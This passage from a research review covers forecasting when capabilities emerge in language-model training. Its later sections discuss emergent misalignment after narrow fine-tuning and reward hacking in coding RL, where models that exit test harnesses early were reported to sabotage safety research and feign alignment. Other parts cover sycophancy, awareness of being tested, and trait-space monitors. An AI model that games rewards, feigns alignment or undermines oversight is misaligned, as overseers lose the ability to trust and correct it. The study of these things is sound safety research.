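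The curve is only approximate, since some heads formed slightly below it, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3. Aoyama and colleagues guess that the thresholds for natural text are a frequency of 0.1 to 0.2 and a reliability of 0.1 to 0.15, well below the curve. A developer therefore couldn't apply the curve directly to a real dataset.

In another experiment, they trained models on nine artificial languages that differed in structure. No language produced induction heads when frequency and reliability were both 0.1. In languages where each token was independent of the one before, the prefix-matching score showed no induction heads even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, although other measures showed partial signs of copying. Finer differences between the languages mattered only near the boundary where heads began to form. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3,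 heads formed in only one language, which had groups of similar words and, like English, a few very common words and many rare ones.

Dong found a similar threshold by continuing to train small Pythia models on plain text mixed with passages of repeated tokens. The skill never appeared when these passages made up 20% of each batch, even with eight times as much data per batch, and always appeared at 35% or more. These percentages apply only to this set-up, since Pythia's ordinary training produced induction heads without added passages.

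No special batch of data seems to trigger the onset. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) identified the training examples that contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. Influential examples from before or after the transition worked just as well when moved into the transition. This fits a formula that depends on the amount of training, not the order of the data.

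### Forecasting a single run

The formula gives the same onset for every run with the same B and C, but Howe's 30 runs, which shared both, learned to continue a repeated sequence at different times. When a previous-token head formed in each run predicted the order in which the runs learned this almost perfectly. That prediction was available a median of 975 steps in advance, compared with 50 steps for the rule based on the training loss.

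Howe set the alarm to trigger when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. The skill counted as learned once repetition improved the model's predictions by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. He used half of the runs to derive a forecast window of about 300 steps, which contained the actual emergence time in all 15 of the other runs.

He then tested the rule on new runs without changing it. The onset fell within the predicted window, 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, in all ten runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive data and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. Small early improvements in copying were almost uncorrelated with the timing of the onset (ρ = −0.03).

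*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared Pythia models with different seeds and found that previous-token heads, the precursors of induction heads, appeared at consistent times but in different places in the network. A developer would therefore have to monitor many heads instead of one chosen in advance.

Predicting when induction heads will form also doesn't identify which heads will matter later. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads in three public models, each with about a billion active weights. Of all the heads that qualified as induction heads either when the skill first formed or at the end of training, only about a third qualified at both points.

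### Runs in which the skill can't appear

Howe also needed runs that should produce no alarm, because a rule that always raises one would catch every skill. He used the ten runs without repetition in their data and trained five more with only one layer. The precursor rule gave no false alarms on any of the fifteen.

The test was easy in these runs because attending to the previous token helped only with copying. In Howe's harder language, attending to the previous token also helps with ordinary prediction. The previous-token head formed there in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400, and the rule gave ten false alarms.

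The solution was a test that required both a previous-token head and a small early improvement in copying. Neither sign was reliable alone, but together they gave no false alarms in either language. In the ten runs of the harder language that learned the skill, the combined test ranked the emergence times perfectly and gave a median lead time of 1,900 steps. But ten blocked runs are a small sample. Even a test with a false-alarm rate of 26% would have about a 5% chance of giving no false alarms in them.

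### A ratio instead of a fixed delay

The 975-step delay between the precursor and the skill holds only while training proceeds at a similar speed. When Howe halved the learning rate, the delay became 2.3 times as long, and halving the batch size had almost the same effect.

The ratio of the alarm time to the emergence time was much more stable. Across 80 runs, the median ratio was 84%, and the middle half of the runs fell between 82.5% and 86.5%. The skill therefore emerges at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. These runs used the combined rule in the harder language and the simple precursor rule elsewhere.

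For example, if the alarm comes at step 5,000, the forecast is step 5,950, with a window from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe found the ratio after seeing the data, so he fixed this window and tested it on five new runs with a learning rate he hadn't used before. All five fell inside it. He can't yet explain why the ratio is so stable.

Dong independently arrived at a similar constant, 1.241, from five Pythia models, and it predicted the onset in six other Pythia models with a median error of 5%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all Pythia models share the same B and C, and the onset in all five that Howe checked fell between the same two checkpoints. Predicting the same onset for every model could have worked well too. The constant for OLMo-1B, 1.244, is more informative because that model comes from a different developer and was trained on different data.

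Public checkpoints confirm that the precursor comes before the skill, but they are usually too far apart to test the ratio. Howe found that an OLMo model had the precursor at 8 billion tokens and the skill at 12 billion. A model from the next OLMo generation had the precursor at 1 billion and the skill at 21 billion, with no measurements in between.

All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. Howe's controlled runs used two-layer transformers and artificial languages, and his public models had at most about a billion weights. The largest model that Aoyama and colleagues trained had 350 million weights. A developer of a much larger model usually has only one run at that size, with no similar runs for calibrating the rule and no blocked runs for counting false alarms. The method also needs a known precursor. Researchers had worked out how induction heads depend on previous-token heads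 before anyone used previous-token heads to forecast induction heads, and most skills that developers worry about have no known precursor.

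## Language-model checkpoints, where different models learn in a similar order

For a skill with no known precursor, a developer can instead use the order in which earlier models learned skills to predict the order in a new one. This works if different language models learn skills in much the same order, an idea that Liu, Sun and colleagues call the implicit curriculum hypothesis. They tested it on public models with 410 million to 13 billion weights.

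### Ninety-one tasks

They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as capitalising a letter or naming a country's capital. Another 38 composite tasks chain simple ones together, such as translating "hola" into English and writing the result in capitals. The models come from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia), and the researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each from its first trillion training tokens. A task emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. The typical order was:

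| Order | Skills | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copying | gTpigTHK → gTpigTHK |
| 2 | Simple changes to text, finding facts in a passage, working out who a pronoun refers to | b → B |
| 3 | Logic | Rain makes the ground wet. It rains. Is the ground wet? → yes |
| 4 | Simple world knowledge | Afghanistan → Kabul |
| 5 | Multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning | Start with 10, subtract 3, multiply by 4 → 28 |

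The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. With 91 tasks and no ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that a task's rank typically differs by about 16 places between the two models. The order of broad groups of tasks is therefore much easier to predict than the order of neighbouring tasks.

These figures cover the 45 pairs that ten models form. The study's text mentions only nine models, but its table of correlations also includes Pythia-2.8B. An appendix leaves that model out, so it has 36 pairs.

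A developer could use the order in which older models learned tasks to forecast the order for a new model. The forecast would not give the times at which the new model learns them, and it would cover only tasks that someone had already tested on an older model.

Similar size seems to matter at least as much as shared training data. The learning order of OLMo-2 1B is closer to that of Pythia-1.4B (0.92), which trained on different data, than to that of OLMo-2 13B (0.72), which is from its own family. Two small models probably fail to learn many of the same tasks, and those tasks tie for last place in both orders, which may explain part of the agreement.

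### What widely spaced checkpoints miss

Liu, Sun and colleagues say their checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. With either spacing, there are only about 20 possible emergence times for 91 tasks, so many of the tasks get the same one.

The order of the earliest skills is the hardest to determine. Pythia models form induction heads between 1 and 2 billion tokens, long before a checkpoint at 20 billion. If a model learned copying at 2 billion tokens and capitalising at 15 billion, both would first appear at that checkpoint. The data also can't show whether a skill emerged suddenly or gradually between two checkpoints.

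A single emergence time doesn't show whether the skill lasts. Howe found that the best induction score in Pythia-70M fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens of training. The comparison also doesn't separate differences between models from differences between seeds, like those Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia.

A list of tasks also covers only the skills someone thought to test. According to Liu, Sun and colleagues, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) showed that sudden improvements are common during training but don't show up in the average loss. Some of these improvements may be in skills that no task on the list measures.

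### Why the threshold changes the agreement

The models agree much less if the threshold for each task is a share of the model's own best score. This example, which gives accuracies on two tasks at four checkpoints, shows how a relative threshold can reverse the order.

| | 100 billion tokens | 200 billion | 300 billion | 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, capitalising | 20% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
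| Large model, translating | 5% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Small model, capitalising | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Small model, translating | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |

With a fixed threshold of 50%, both models learn to capitalise first. The large model learns to translate later, and the small model never does. If the threshold is instead half of each model's best score on each skill, the order in the large model stays the same, but the small model passes its threshold for translating (4%) at 100 billion tokens and its threshold for capitalising (40%) only at 300 billion. The small model then appears to learn to translate first, even though its best translation score is only 8%.

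Liu, Sun and colleagues compared four definitions of emergence across the 36 pairs:

| Threshold | Average ρ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

They prefer fixed thresholds, which they think mark the point where the model's method for a task starts to work. But fixed thresholds also mix how early a model starts to learn a task with how good it eventually gets. For OLMo-2 13B and Pythia-1.4B, ρ is 0.72 with the 50% threshold but only 0.09 when the threshold is half of the best score. Much of the agreement between those two models may therefore reflect which tasks are hard to master.

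Fixed thresholds have practical problems too. Some of the logic tasks use true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the 50% threshold is too low for them. Each of the three main logic tasks also has only 12 questions, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

### Composite tasks and their components

If a model builds composite skills from simple ones, a composite task should emerge no earlier than its components. This was true in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 "weak inversions" the composite task emerged before one of its components, and in 3 "strong inversions" it emerged before both. Liu, Sun and colleagues don't explain how 38 composite tasks give 76 cases.

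The test is lenient because a tie counts as agreement and widely spaced checkpoints produce many ties. Twelve of the composite tasks also require writing a whole word backwards. The models usually never learned to do this, and a task that is never learned can't be learned before its components.

All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter. The example for the component task uses a whole sentence, while the composite tasks use single words, so the component task may be the harder test. A model may also learn a composite task directly, as Minniti and colleagues' networks did with many child puzzles.

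### Predicting one learning curve from others

Liu, Sun and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task changes during training, without using that task's test results. They used function vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise what happens inside a model while it performs a task. To get one, they gave the model many prompts with solved examples of the task, kept the prompts it answered correctly, and averaged the model's internal activity just before the answer. For most models they used the full output of one layer.

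They then used kernel regression, as in the image experiments, with tasks in place of images. The predicted accuracy at training step t is

a(t) = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + …

where a₁(t), a₂(t) and so on are the accuracies on the other tasks at the same step. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on depend only on how similar the function vectors are, so they stay the same throughout training.

The average R² for the held-out tasks ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across nine models. For translating French into English capitals, the predicted curve for OLMo-2 7B had an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 2 percentage points. For translating English into French capitals, R² was only 0.51.

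Here R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual accuracy curves, so it compares their shapes but not their heights. If actual accuracy rises from 0 to 90% and the predicted curve has the same shape but rises only to 30%, R² is 1. When the researchers used only simple tasks to predict composite ones, R² for OLMo-2 13B was 0.86, but the average error was 24 percentage points. When they also used the other composite tasks, the average error was 10 points.

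None of this is a forecast from the training data. The function vector is computed from correct answers, so the model must already be able to do the task. The method also needs the other tasks' accuracies at the same step it predicts. A developer might be able to make a calibrated forecast for a new run using function vectors and learning curves from a finished model, but that would be a different experiment.

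### From single words to longer phrases

Next-word predictions allow a more detailed comparison because they don't require a list of tasks. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) studied 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Some of the models were transformers, and others used Mamba or RWKV, architectures that process text without standard attention.

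They compared each model's word probabilities with those from simple counts. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram probability is how often a word follows the n − 1 words before it. If a sentence starts "once upon a", word frequency alone (n = 1) makes "the" the most likely next word. Counting what follows "a" (n = 2) makes common nouns and adjectives more likely, and counting what follows all three words (n = 4) makes "time" very likely.

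Every model's predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then two-word counts, then three-word counts, and so on up to five words, the longest sequence the researchers tested. As the predictions came to match the counts for longer word sequences better, they matched those for shorter ones worse, especially in larger models.

Michaelov and colleagues then predicted each model's log-probabilities from word frequency, the five-word count, and how similar the word's meaning is to that of the preceding words. Together, these accounted for the most variance early in training, when word frequency had its greatest influence. At that peak, they accounted for 86% to 98%, depending on the model. The share then fell but stayed above half, even in the largest models.

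The order was again more consistent than the timing. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller of two GPT-2 models was earlier than the larger. The models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, generally needed fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though each of their steps contained a quarter as many tokens.

### Signs inside the model

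Some researchers look for changes inside a model that come before a skill. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained transformers of six sizes on eight tasks, including sorting, addition and multiplication. At each checkpoint, he measured how many directions the network's internal activity effectively used during a task. If p₁, p₂, … are the singular values of that activity divided by their total, the measure is

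RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally strong directions give a RankMe of 4. If one direction has a 97% share and three others have 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2.

RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps, then recovered, and accuracy on the hard tasks rose only later. RankMe gave no usable warning for simple tasks, because the networks learned them during the fall. A separate test showed that the networks held useful information before they could use it. Just before a network learned a task, a simple classifier reading its internal activity identified the correct output token 70% to 99% of the time. But the classifier itself does some learning, and it can score well on some tasks even when the network's weights are random.

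Pythia-2.8B showed a similar pattern on a hard deduction task. RankMe reached its minimum by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still zero at step 10,000, then reached 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. Billa puts RankMe's lead over accuracy at about 49,000 steps.

This is weak evidence that a model is about to learn a particular skill. RankMe also reached its minimum by step 256 on all seven other test sets, so the signal comes at about the same time whatever the task. Pythia-410M effectively gave a false alarm, since it showed the same fall and recovery on the deduction task but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. Billa also found that RankMe doesn't predict the order in which models learn tasks of about equal difficulty.

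*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports an early sign more closely tied to one skill, the ability to find a stated fact in a text. After 17 billion tokens, OLMo-2 7B chose the right answer out of four 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing. But a pattern based on where the relevant fact appeared already explained 29% of the variance in the model's internal activity. This result comes from a few checkpoints of one model, so it doesn't establish how far ahead of the skill the sign usually appears, or how often it appears without the skill following.

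### Three explanations for a shared order

A shared order doesn't show that data statistics cause it. Different models might learn in the same order because their training corpora or architectures are similar, or because some tasks are harder for any learner. For example, adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two, whatever the corpus.

Liu, Sun and colleagues deliberately included two LLM360 models trained on very different data, Amber (mostly ordinary language) and Crystal (more code). The two still learned in a similar order, with a ρ of 0.87. This seems to count against the first explanation, but corpora that look different can have similar statistics. When Michaelov and colleagues predicted a model's behaviour using n-gram counts from a corpus it hadn't trained on, the results barely changed.

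Mamba and RWKV models also went through the n-gram phases, so the phases don't require the transformer architecture. Michaelov and colleagues trained six models of each architecture on the same text in the same order. From step 80 on, the word probabilities from any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93. The researchers suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main cause of this similarity. The Mamba and RWKV models were small and saw only about 2 billion tokens, so the result covers word statistics and not skills such as multistep arithmetic.

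Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many neural networks to classify the same images and found that they learned the images in a similar order, even when their architectures differed. The shared order disappeared when they shuffled the labels, and on some artificial images they designed. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned real images in a different order from the networks. The order therefore depends on both the data and the type of learner, so a task's difficulty depends partly on the learner.

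### Changing the data

The most direct evidence about data statistics comes from experiments that change them. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can choose the country it has seen more often, always choose the first or the last one mentioned, or compare the areas. They tracked which of these strategies best explained the model's answers during training.

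They trained models with 163 million weights on ordinary text, mixed with varying amounts of sentences that made correct comparisons.

| Comparison sentences in the data | What the answers depended on, in order |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | Frequency, then position |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then area (from about step 2,500) |
| 1% | Frequency, then area (within 1,000 steps) |

They also selected texts that mentioned all countries about equally often. This greatly weakened the frequency phase and made the models learn the correct comparison sooner. The selection may also have changed the topics of the texts, so the cause is less certain.

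The data therefore determined which phases appeared and when, but not their order. Much larger OLMo-2 models, which trained without added comparison sentences, mostly followed the same order. The 32-billion-weight model began to compare areas correctly at about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-weight model at about a trillion. The models with 1 and 7 billion weights never did. Model size can therefore also affect which phases appear and when, and a forecast based only on the corpus would miss this effect.

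### Counting before training

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) used a corpus to predict when Pythia models learn individual facts. For each fact, he used counts of one-, two- and three-word sequences to measure how strongly the corpus favoured the right answer over a particular wrong one. He calibrated the forecast by fitting the relation between these measurements and learning on one set of facts, then applied it unchanged to new facts.

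The formula correctly predicted whether a model would learn a fact in 79% to 85% of cases. The table compares the typical error in its predicted learning times, expressed as a factor, with the error from predicting the same time for every fact.

| Model | Forecast from word counts | Same time for every fact |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.9 | 2.0 |

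The counts helped a lot for the middle model but hardly at all for the largest, so they aren't yet a reliable way to predict timing.

Picozzi also used artificial languages to test whether the counts matter causally. He randomly assigned otherwise identical facts to two groups. Short word sequences were enough to identify the right answer in the first group, while the second required longer sequences. In the first language, the second group took about 4.3 times as long to learn. In further tests with three transformer designs and two other languages, it took 1.75 to 2.86 times as long. This fits Michaelov and colleagues' finding that models match short n-grams before long ones.

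*LMEnt* (2025) reports that models recall frequent facts better, but that frequency doesn't fully determine which facts they learn and forget. The point in training at which a fact first appears may also matter.

Predicting when a model will learn a task is harder than predicting when it will learn a fact, because a forecaster has to decide which text counts as practice for the task. Sentences that name a country's capital clearly help with the capitals task, but it is much less clear which sentences help with multistep arithmetic. Forecasters don't have to make this decision if they use the spectrum that Zhao and Thrampoulidis derive from text, but it ranks abstract concepts instead of tasks.

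### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To separate the three explanations, researchers could change the corpus and the architecture independently. In their pure forms, the explanations predict different results:

| Change | If data statistics set the order | If architecture sets the order | If task difficulty sets the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task frequencies, with the same architecture | Order changes | Order stays | Order stays |
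| Architecture, with the same corpus | Order stays | Order changes | Order stays |

Frequency is probably only part of the explanation, so it also matters how much the learning time changes. Suppose a model learns capitalising at 50 billion tokens and translating at 150 billion. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, making translated text four times as common should bring translating forward to about 38 billion tokens, ahead of capitalising. If translating moves only to 100 billion, frequency affects when it is learned, but quadrupling it isn't enough to reverse the order.

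The researchers would have to write down the predicted order before training, use several seeds, and save many checkpoints during the first 20 billion tokens. They would also need to keep the total amount of text and the other topics as constant as possible, which Chan and colleagues found difficult with real documents.

A less precise test could avoid new training by using existing checkpoints from unusual training runs. *ZGCM-1* (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model with the Muon optimiser and released intermediate checkpoints. For roughly the first trillion tokens, the general text was sorted from simple to complex vocabulary. If this model learned the 91 tasks in the usual order, the shared order would not depend on the usual optimiser or on randomly ordered text. If the order were different, researchers would still have to work out whether the optimiser, the sorting or the model's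 modified attention had changed it.

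## Misaligned behaviour that appears partway through training

Harmful tendencies can also appear partway through training, and researchers have studied two cases closely. In the first, a finished model is fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) on a narrow set of bad examples and begins giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In the second, a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks begins to misbehave elsewhere. Researchers have had some success in predicting whether fine-tuning will lead to such harmful answers and when a model will start cheating. But none of the studies below calculates from the training data when the broader misbehaviour will begin.

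### Harmful answers after narrow fine-tuning

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. Its answers on topics unrelated to code then included talk of harming people and taking over the world, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

To find out when it appears, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. The models completed 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored the completions. A checkpoint counted as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. Seven runs of about 40 steps became misaligned:

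| Model | Last safe step | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before the broader harm became detectable. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found a similar sequence, in which style and persona changed first and alignment changed last. Alignment made up about 3% of the total change in behaviour.

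Schreiber and Goldstein identified these moments only afterwards, and the timings are approximate. A "safe" checkpoint is one where the test found no significant harm, so a larger test might have found harm earlier. The two Qwen3-235B runs also became harmful at different times on the same dataset, so a forecast based on the dataset alone couldn't have been right about both.

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion weights. Much smaller models also become misaligned when trained on other data, such as bad medical advice.

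### Warning signs and forecasts

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reduced the problem to a very small change in the weights. They froze the model and trained only an adapter, a product BA of two thin matrices that is added to an existing weight matrix. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition to misalignment in this setting and two possible signals of it: a spike in gradient size and a sudden turn in the adapter's path.

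If v(t) is the adapter's vector at step t, the cosine of the angle between v(t+5) − v(t) and v(t−5) − v(t) measures how sharply the adapter's path turns at that step. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it reverses.

Rao and colleagues tested both signals on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, training it in phases that alternated between risky and safe financial advice. The adapter turned sharply near step 200 of the first phase but not in later phases, and the turn didn't match the rise in misaligned answers. The gradient's only clear spike was near step 200, and they consider it spurious. They tested one model and mainly one dataset, so the signals may still work in the original setting, but they aren't reliable precursors in general.

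In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a more accurate monitor. They measured how far a model's internal activity had moved along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and fitted the relation between this movement and the share of misaligned answers. On new datasets, the monitor flagged 213 of the 217 checkpoints where more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251.

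The monitor detected misalignment but gave almost no advance notice of it. In 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The median lead time was zero, with checkpoints 10 steps apart. The monitor is still useful as a substitute for behavioural tests because it takes fewer resources.

A forecast made before fine-tuning is possible if the question is only whether misalignment will appear. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their forecaster combines four numbers:

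- how often this kind of failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes towards it, as rated by a language model that reads the data
- how broadly the dataset pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model already fails in this way

The forecaster, with weights fitted on weaker models, was tested on five stronger ones with new datasets. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it didn't, it ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Its mean squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.172 for always forecasting 22%, the approximate share of cases where failures appeared. Frontier models asked directly for a forecast did much worse, and two of them were right about half the time on a balanced set, no better than guessing.

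This calibrated forecast gives no time, and Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not match behaviour in open conversation.

### Whether the general solution is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit it by learning to be harmful in general or only about medicine. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that the general solution is easier to induce. A related experiment in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. They tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that stayed better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss.

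The ease and stability of two solutions can suggest which one training will favour, but not when the model will reach it. They also don't indicate whether the model will learn broad misalignment before or after the other things it learns during fine-tuning, so they don't predict the order of learning.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the narrow task came first, which seems to contradict the claim about ease, but both tests could be measuring the same mode at different strengths. Suppose a single harmful mode with s = 2 grows from 0.001, as in a two-layer linear network. If the model writes insecure code once the mode reaches half strength, but answers unrelated questions harmfully only at 90%, the insecure code appears at 1.90τ and the harmful answers at 2.45τ, even though the model never learned a narrow solution.

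A spectral account could turn the claim about ease into a forecast. An adapter BA is a two-layer linear network inside a larger model. If its weights start small and balanced, gradient descent would first strengthen the adapter along the strongest singular pattern of the gradient on the new data. A developer could compute that gradient before fine-tuning and check whether its strongest patterns match directions associated with general harmfulness. If they match, the model should learn the general solution first.

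The calculation would only be approximate. Adapters usually start with one matrix at zero and the other at random values, and this imbalance weakens the ordering by strength. Developers also tend to train them with Adam or a variant, which narrows the gaps between modes. Predicting the timing would still require a constant from an earlier run.

### Misalignment that follows reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a model can pass a badly designed test system by writing a program that exits before any test has run.

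MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied this in coding tasks from the company's real training. They told models about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through artificial documents, and then trained them on tasks where the hacks worked. According to accounts in later replications, the models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned.

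In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tracked when misalignment appeared in a replication with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model for 24 steps on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. In runs where the model learned to hack, misalignment rose as hacking became more common, and hacking eventually reached about 100% of answers. Runs where the model never learned to hack showed no such rise.

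The training method helps explain why hacking and misalignment move together. It calculates an advantage for each answer by subtracting the average reward for the same problem from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer in eight gets a reward of 1 for hacking and the others get 0, the hack's advantage is about 2.6. If all eight hack, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that problem. Jose and Stastny argue that each run is therefore trained on hacking mainly during the transition to it, so the total amount is about the same whenever the transition happens. Consistent with this, misalignment stayed flat in a second set of runs once hacking had reached its maximum.

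The link between hacking and misalignment is weaker in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models from the OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS families. When the prompt included hints about the hacks, all four learned to hack under most settings, but misalignment was inconsistent. They usually tested one checkpoint, chosen by hand just after hacking peaked, so most of their results provide little evidence about when misalignment begins. The start of hacking therefore suggests that misalignment may follow but doesn't guarantee it.

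Neither replication predicted when misalignment would rise, but the hacking itself may have a precursor. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) asked checkpoints of a 14-billion-weight coding model whether proposed solutions were correct, whether the flawed tests would accept them, and how someone could exploit the difference. The model became able to answer these questions in that order, all before sustained hacking began. When checkpoints scored high but showed little visible hacking, heavy hacking followed later in training. The scores also tracked misalignment outside coding.

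When the researchers switched to a reward that measured real success, hacking fell but the scores stayed high. While that reward was in place, an alarm based on the scores would have been false, as in Howe's runs where the skill was blocked. Hacking returned quickly once they brought back the flawed reward, so high scores seem to indicate that a model is ready to hack, but not that it is about to. Larger models may show similar signs, since OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward.

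### Sycophancy, refusal and awareness of being tested

Other studies compare whole stages of training. After pretraining a model on ordinary text, developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent after pretraining but present in every later checkpoint. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. It examines whether a model's earlier checkpoints predict on which questions it will later give in to the user.

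Refusal also appears late. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that OLMo models rarely refused harmful requests after pretraining, but refused nearly all of them after fine-tuning on conversations. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of moral questions forms during pretraining, while the mechanism for refusing forms afterwards. The closest earlier representation had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with this mechanism, so it would have been a weak precursor.

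Some of the internal representations involved in misaligned behaviour form long before the behaviour appears. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions representing character traits form early in pretraining and can still be used to steer the finished model. A developer who found such a direction would know that the model could express the trait, but not when it would start to.

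*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) measured how often OLMo-3 models said they were being tested. The rate was negligible throughout pretraining, rose with fine-tuning on conversations, fell with preference training and rose again with reinforcement learning, so awareness of being tested has no single emergence time.

These studies mostly show the training stage in which a behaviour appears, but not the exact step. A developer could often guess the stage by reading the data, since example conversations typically include refusals and ordinary web text contains few. Predicting the step would require many checkpoints within each stage.

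### Obstacles to a forecast

The exact theories apply only when the behaviour corresponds to a separable mode, the data contain enough examples of it, and the data stay the same during training. The developer also needs a test that measures the behaviour accurately. Misaligned behaviour may meet none of these conditions.

**Misalignment may not be one mode.** *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that fine-tuned models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways. Golechha and colleagues trained an OLMo model that framed a coworker in 65% of tests but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of questions. Nghiem and colleagues found that a single direction explained 78.6% of the movement across their seven traits. However, harmless maths training moved two of their four models in the same direction, and two Llama runs that had moved equally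 far along it gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers the best reply. Removing a small set of directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment to zero, while removing a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to an unmodified model made it misaligned, and adding them more strongly made it more so. Different harmful behaviours may therefore share a cause even if they appear at different times. A forecaster could try to predict how strongly these directions will grow, then use a separate threshold for each behaviour to estimate when it will appear.

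**In reinforcement learning, the data change with the model.** A spectrum computed from the first answers may be out of date after a few steps. The best solution is to simulate the changing data, as *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) does. For each coding problem, its simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other result. At each step it draws answers from these probabilities, then updates them using effects learned from earlier runs. A hack on one problem can make hacks on other problems more likely.

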